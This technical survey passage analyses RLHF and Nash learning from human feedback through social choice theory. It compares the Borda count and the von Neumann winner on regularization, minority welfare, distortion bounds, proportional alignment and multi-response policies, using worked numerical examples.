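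*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that Nash learning from human feedback inherits the von Neumann winner's advantages, including support for the majority and robustness to irrelevant alternatives. In the 60–40 example, a penalty above 0.43 removes both advantages, because adding C then moves the lead from A to B. Liu and colleagues say that the penalty is typically small in practice, which favors the argument in *Jackpot!*, but how small it must be depends on the preferences. With a penalty of 0.1, a 60% majority prevails in this example but a 51% majority does not.

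### When the reference policy is uneven

Real reference policies produce some responses far more often than others. In the game, training raises a response's probability relative to the reference according to its win rate. A Condorcet winner that starts out rare can therefore gain more, relative to the reference, than any other response and still not become the most likely.

Suppose the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%. C has the lowest win rate against any policy, so training always reduces its share. C's share therefore stays below a fifth, which keeps A's win rate above B's at every t. But A becomes more likely than B only when t is below about 0.08. If annotators compare samples from this reference policy, A also has the highest Borda score, so reward learning raises A's probability by the largest factor too. The two methods disagree about which response to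 raise most only when C makes up more than a fifth of the reference policy's responses.

A response that the reference policy never produces has zero probability under both formulas, however popular it would be with annotators. If that response is the Condorcet winner, weakening the penalty won't help. Developers would have to remove the penalty entirely or first change the reference policy so that it sometimes produces the response.

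### Which properties the penalty improves

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), claims that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. According to its abstract, the Borda count "still fails to satisfy key social choice axioms even when regularized". The paper presents this difference as a reason to prefer training methods based on the von Neumann winner. The abstract doesn't name the axioms, describe how the paper adapts them to regularized policies, or outline the proofs.

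The 60–40 example supports the claim about the Borda count, since reward learning favors B over A, the Condorcet winner, at every t. But a penalty can't improve on the usual Condorcet criterion, because the game without a penalty always chooses A. Any penalty leaves some probability on B and C, and a strong one makes B the most likely response. The von Neumann winner also already has clone consistency and population-consistency, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes, so a penalty can't improve on those either unless they are defined differently.

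The von Neumann winner has more room for improvement because of its known weaknesses. The regularized formula shows that a penalty reduces at least three of them.

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a tiny change in votes can reverse the result. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the equilibrium changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the margins. The same argument works for the Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the penalty has weight t and no vote share changes by more than δ, at most δ/(2t) of the probability moves between responses. When t is 0.5, errors of up to 5 percentage points in the vote shares move at most 5 percentage points of probability.

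Staying close to a reference model also reduces the effect of near-copies. In an earlier example, a reworded version of A took all of A's probability because 51% of annotators preferred it. If t is 0.1 and the reference model gives both versions equal probability, the reworded one is at most 11% more likely than the original.

Finally, a strong penalty makes extra support less likely to hurt a response. In the example where 10% of annotators moved A above B, A's probability fell from 40% to 29%. With t at 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the same change raises it from 32% to 34%. This is because a strong penalty brings win rates close to Borda scores, and moving a response up never lowers its Borda score. The same closeness to the Borda count also lets B overtake the Condorcet winner, so developers can't get the full benefit without some of that drawback.

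The regularized game still satisfies population-consistency, one of the two conditions that Brandl and colleagues use to single out the von Neumann winner. If two groups of annotators produce the same policy from the same reference and penalty, each response must have the same win rate against that policy in both groups. These win rates stay the same when the groups are combined, so the combined group has the same equilibrium policy.

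With regularization, unanimity holds only in a weaker form. Every annotator prefers B to C in the 60–40 example, but the regularized policy still sometimes produces C. However, B has a higher win rate than C against any policy, so training always raises B's probability relative to C's. Reward learning gives the same guarantee when it can set each reward independently. These comparisons concern which responses a method favors, whereas *Distortion of AI Alignment* compares the methods by average utility.

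### Minority preferences with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues study which responses a trained model keeps producing as the penalty shrinks to zero. Assuming no ties, they prove that the game leads to a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, at least three responses keep some probability. Reward learning tends to collapse to one response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. Since Condorcet winners become rare in their model as the list of responses grows, they conclude that the game can preserve minority preferences "without explicit regularization".

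This is a weak sense of preserving minority preferences, because it requires only that the policy produce several responses, which may not include a large minority's favorite. In the earlier example with a fourth response, D, the von Neumann winner never produces D, although 49% of annotators rank D first. In the 60–40 example, it never produces the favorite of the 40% minority.

The result also depends on the panels of labelers being small, because a small panel can by chance fail to show the wider population's Condorcet winner. If the population has such a winner and the list of responses is fixed, then with enough labelers the game would almost always return to a single response.

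Under both methods, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy leaves some probability on every response that policy can produce, but not necessarily in proportion to the response's support among annotators. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40, and the reference policy produces only these two, equally often. Under reward learning, the ratio of A's probability to B's is (0.6/0.4)^(1/t), where t is the weight on the penalty. When t is 1, the trained policy produces A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. When t is 0.1, it produces A 98% of the time. If the reference policy instead produces A 90% of the time, the trained policy produces it 93% of the time even when t is 1.

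Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this mismatch as a bias built into standard RLHF and call its extreme form "preference collapse". They propose a different regularizer to make the policy's probabilities match annotators' preferences.

The regularized game's solution doesn't generally match vote shares either. With two responses and equal reference probabilities, the ratio of A's probability to B's is e^((p − 0.5)/t), where p is A's share of the vote and t is the strength of the penalty. Matching a 60–40 split requires t to be about 0.25, while matching a 90–10 split requires about 0.18, so no single penalty strength can reproduce both.

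## Welfare and the treatment of minorities

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and 49% prefer B. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the Borda count and the von Neumann winner both lead to a model that always answers with A, however much the minority loses. If the 51% rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the 49% rate A at 0 and B at 1, the average rating is about 0.31 for A and 0.75 for B.

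The main argument for majority rule is that it counts everyone's vote equally, but this allows a majority that barely cares to outvote a minority that cares a great deal. The harm also depends on whether the same people keep losing, which a pooled preference matrix doesn't show. If 49% of people are outvoted on every prompt, everyone gets the answer they prefer about half the time when the minority is made up of different people each time, but people who are always in the minority never do.

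### Average utility and the Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how training on feedback could harm a minority of the people who use a company's college admissions assistant. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and find information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, slightly inconvenient. Most feedback therefore favors leaving it out, and training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. Low-income students then miss information they need to judge whether they can afford college.

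Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 0.05 each from a mention of the grant, while the other 20% gain 0.9 each. The average gain is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, but the vote is 80 to 20 against the mention. The response without the mention therefore wins under both the Borda count and the von Neumann winner. A model trained on numerical ratings by least-squares regression would score the response with the mention higher, because with enough data it learns each response's average rating.

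Economists call a person's benefit from a response its utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people, when each person ranks all the responses by their own utilities. If those utilities follow a bell curve, a good response and an excellent one differ a lot in utility but little in percentile. The Borda count therefore gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than average utility does. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

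The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when each person's utility for a response equals that response's average plus a random deviation, drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. Under a mild further condition, the share of people who prefer y to z then depends only on the gap between the two averages, and exceeds one half when y's average is higher. The response with the highest average is therefore both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner. The Pell Grant case violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions about mentioning the grant vary far more than opinions of the alternative.

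The Borda count can fail to choose the option with the highest average utility, even when the majority in every pairwise comparison prefers the option with the higher average. In the 60–40 example, suppose the 60% group rates A 1, B 0.2 and C 0, and the 40% group rates B 0.3, C 0.1 and A 0. The averages are 0.6 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.04 for C. The pairwise majorities rank the options in the same order, but the Borda count chooses B.

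### What comparisons can't reveal

An earlier set of ratings for the same rankings gave B an average of 0.94 and A an average of 0.6. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which ratings are true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their proof assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If people make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, the mistakes contain information about strength of preference. Suppose each annotator chooses y over z with probability

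1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

where u is that annotator's utility and η measures how sharply choices follow utilities (η no longer means the step size in self-play). This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. In the earlier ratings, the 60% group prefers A to B by only 0.1. If η is 5, 38% of that group's votes go to B by mistake, while almost none of the 40% group's votes go to A. B then beats A by 62 to 38. A keeps its majority only if η is above about 16.

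Even with these mistakes, votes can't always show which response has the higher average utility. Let η be 5, and suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while 80% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. A receives 99% of the first group's votes and 38% of the second group's, so the vote is almost even, but A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the vote almost even but makes B the better response. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility.

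Developers could learn more about people's preferences by collecting more information from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also help, and the time they take to decide may show how strongly they feel. This information matters even more to developers who care about how benefits are distributed, because an even split can mean either indifference or strong disagreement.

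### How much average utility a rule can lose

No rule can always find the best response, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much average utility each rule can lose. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any response could provide, divided by the average utility the rule provides, for the population where this ratio is largest. A rule with a distortion of 2 always provides at least half of the highest possible average utility.

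The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone's choices follow the formula above with the same η, and that developers have unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, the von Neumann winner's distortion is

K = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. The Borda winner's distortion is at most K², which grows like η². For large η, it is also at least about η. With three or more responses, the Borda winner's distortion is greater than the von Neumann winner's at every η.

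| η | Chance of choosing the better of two responses 0.1 apart | Von Neumann winner's distortion | Upper limit on the Borda winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people make fewer mistakes, because mistakes reveal which preferences are weak. If people never make mistakes, distortion is infinite for the Borda count and for every Condorcet consistent rule that returns a single winner. The guarantees therefore depend on mistakes becoming more common as the gap in utility shrinks. Mistakes by an annotator who clicks at random contain no information about strength of preference.

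The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve's slope is 1/4 at zero, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = K⁻¹/4. Because the curve flattens as it rises, for any two responses y and z with average utilities U(y) and U(z),

P(y beats z) − ½ ≤ η × (U(y)/4 − ℓ U(z))

Let y be the von Neumann winner and z the response with the highest average utility. Since y gets at least half the votes against every response, the left side is at least zero. Therefore, U(z) is at most K times U(y).

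The Borda winner can lose to the best response head to head, so its bound takes two steps. It gets at least half the votes against a randomly drawn response, whose average utility is therefore at most K times the Borda winner's. The best response's Borda score is no higher than the Borda winner's, which implies

U(best) ≤ K × U(Borda winner) + (K − 1) × U(random response)

Substituting the first result into the second gives K².

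If each annotator provides only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K for every number of responses. The proof extends the even vote described above to many responses. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response, everyone else slightly prefers any other response, and the votes on every pair split evenly. Since the votes don't show which response is special, no rule can do better than choosing at random.

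When each annotator makes two or more comparisons, a rule might use the fact that the same people keep choosing the special response. The limit then applies only to rules that choose a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Both the Borda count and the von Neumann winner meet this condition. In the proof, the special response has the highest average utility but narrowly loses every majority vote, so it is a Condorcet loser and these rules choose it with probability at most 1/m.

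The results also apply to leaderboards that rank models by a Bradley–Terry score. When η is large, the top model's average utility to users could be about 1/η of another model's.

### Distortion near a reference policy

If developers limit how far the policy can move from the reference policy, the fair comparison is with the best policy within that limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that Nash learning from human feedback still has a distortion of at most K, whatever the reference policy and however developers choose the pairs of responses. The same bound holds if developers use a penalty instead of a limit, as long as the trained policy is compared only with policies that are no farther from the reference policy than it is. The guarantee doesn't cover good responses that the reference policy almost never produces, because no policy within the limit can produce them often.

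Reward learning can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η. Suppose η is 5, 97.5% of annotators rate three responses X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 2.5% rate them at 0, 1 and 0. If almost every response sampled for comparison is Z, the reward model ranks Y above X, because Y gets 3.1% of the votes against Z and X gets 3.0%. Suppose also that the reference policy produces X and Y equally often but Z almost never, so a policy that must stay close to it can only favor X or Y. Reward learning then favors Y, which has an average utility of 0.025, over X, which has 0.195. The game compares X and Y directly, and X wins by 71 to 29.

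This example requires most of the annotators' comparisons to involve a response that the reference policy rarely produces. That is less likely in practice, because developers usually sample responses from a recent version of the model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly reward learning can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy. If developers sample the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion of reward learning can be unlimited.

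### Worst cases and typical cases

A bound for the worst-case population doesn't show which rule does better on most populations. In the 60–40 example, with the earlier ratings and η above 16, the Borda count chooses B, which has an average utility of 0.94, while the von Neumann winner is A, which has an average utility of 0.6.

Losses are also much smaller when people largely agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures agreement by how much average utility would rise if everyone got their own favorite response instead of the best shared one. Compared with the best shared response, the von Neumann winner loses at most K − 1 times that amount. If η is 5, the best shared response has an average utility of 0.80, and personal favorites would raise it to 0.85, the von Neumann winner has an average utility of at least 0.72. The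 worst-case bound alone would guarantee only 0.32.

They also tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure utility. Distortion averaged 1.28 in the group that did worst. Few language model datasets include the ratings needed for this measurement, so the typical loss for chatbots is unknown.

### Probabilities that match support

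Instead of maximizing average utility, developers could give each group's favorite a fair share of the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes two requirements for this:

- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first, for some α above zero that may depend on the population.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting its preferences, a group can't raise its favorite's probability above a limit that increases with the group's size and reaches 1 only if the group is the whole population.

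The Borda winner and the von Neumann winner fail both. Random dictatorship, which returns a random voter's favorite, satisfies both perfectly. But developers can't compute it from pairwise shares, because different distributions of first choices can produce the same shares.

The paper's method gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest share of the vote against any other response. That share is at least the fraction of annotators who rank the response first, since they vote for it in every pair. The method gives 51% A and 49% B in the opening example, 60% A, 40% B and no C in the 60–40 example, and 30% A, 40% B and 30% C in the cycle example. In all three, each response's probability equals the fraction of annotators who rank it first.

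The match isn't always exact. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and each response gets one-third of the answers. A and C then get only two-thirds of their proportional share, while B gets a third although nobody ranks it first. No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee α above 2/m for every population, where m is the number of responses, so any guarantee is weak when m is large.

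Proportionality is incompatible with the Condorcet criterion. In the 60–40 example, the criterion requires choosing A every time, but proportionality requires giving B some probability. Unlike the von Neumann winner, the method also lets an output gain total probability by being copied. If developers add an exact copy of B to the example, the lowest shares are 0.6 for A and 0.4 each for B and its copy, so B's total probability, including the copy, rises from 40% to 57%.

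Developers can move toward majority rule by multiplying each response's weight by e^(bs), where s is the response's lowest share and b is a setting they choose. In the 60–40 example, b = 10 raises A's probability to 92%. As b grows, the method approaches a Condorcet-consistent rule that chooses the response whose worst defeat is narrowest.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, standard RLHF won 77.8% of votes against a movie chosen at random and Nash learning won 77.1%, but both gave some people's favorites no probability. The proportional method with b = 0 won only 59.9% but gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share. The average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with b = 1.

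The results for language models were weaker. When a small model learned the color preferences of 1,000 simulated people, the lowest ratio of a color's probability to its share of first choices was 0.09, compared with zero under DPO. The win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% under DPO. The methods differed much less on two more realistic tasks, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences. The researchers note that measuring proportionality in a language model's answers is an open problem.

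### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that four of them published in 2025. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed vote shares. In the cycle example, three reward models with weights of 30%, 40% and 30% could each represent one group's ranking. Developers don't need to sort annotators into groups first. After fitting the reward models, they can train a policy on each one and choose between the policies at random, show users several answers, or let users pick a policy.

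Random choice violates the Condorcet criterion, since in the 60–40 example the model would answer with B 40% of the time. The vote shares also don't determine a unique set of reward models, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same shares.

### Different answers for different groups

A service that knows something about its users can give them different answers. If half the users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half the reverse, any policy that treats all users alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while one that recognizes the two groups can give 1. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that takes users' group memberships into account. Groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each is not an option. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most K, compared with the best single policy for that group. In the coffee experiment, the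 average distortion in the worst-off group fell from 1.28 to 1.08.

The approach requires developers to choose the groups in advance and to know each user's memberships in training and in use. Smaller groups require more comparisons in total, and groups that don't predict preferences bring no improvement in the worst case. The approach can also fail to select the whole population's Condorcet winner when a group prefers something else. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

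### Several answers to choose from

If a model offers several answers, users can choose among them, and developers don't need to know which group each user belongs to. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that draws k responses independently and lets the user pick one. They prove that some policy guarantees that, whatever single response a rival offers, on average at least k/(k + 1) of users find one of the k responses at least as good. No method can always do better, because if the k responses and the rival's are equally good and users choose among them at random, they pick the rival's 1/(k + 1) of the time.

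Cai and Zheng find the policy through a game with k + 1 players. Each player offers one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. When every player uses the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no other response can win more often than that against k draws from the policy, so those draws meet the guarantee.

In the 60–40 example with two draws, the equilibrium policy produces A 55% of the time and B 45%. About 76% of users then find their favorite among the two responses. The von Neumann winner always produces A, so only 60% of users find their favorite, however many responses the model draws.

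With five draws, the guarantee of 5/6 means that any response that more than a sixth of users like best must sometimes appear. If 20% of the admissions assistant's users have low incomes and most of them want to read about the Pell Grant, an answer that mentions it would have some chance of appearing, provided more than a sixth of all users like that answer best.

The policy doesn't satisfy the Condorcet criterion, because it can't always produce the majority's favorite. It also depends on users reading several answers, or on the service predicting which one they would pick. If a model trained for five draws produces only one, its guarantee drops to 1/6, versus 1/2 for the von Neumann winner. Training is also harder, since no general theorem shows that self-play reaches the equilibrium with more than two players.
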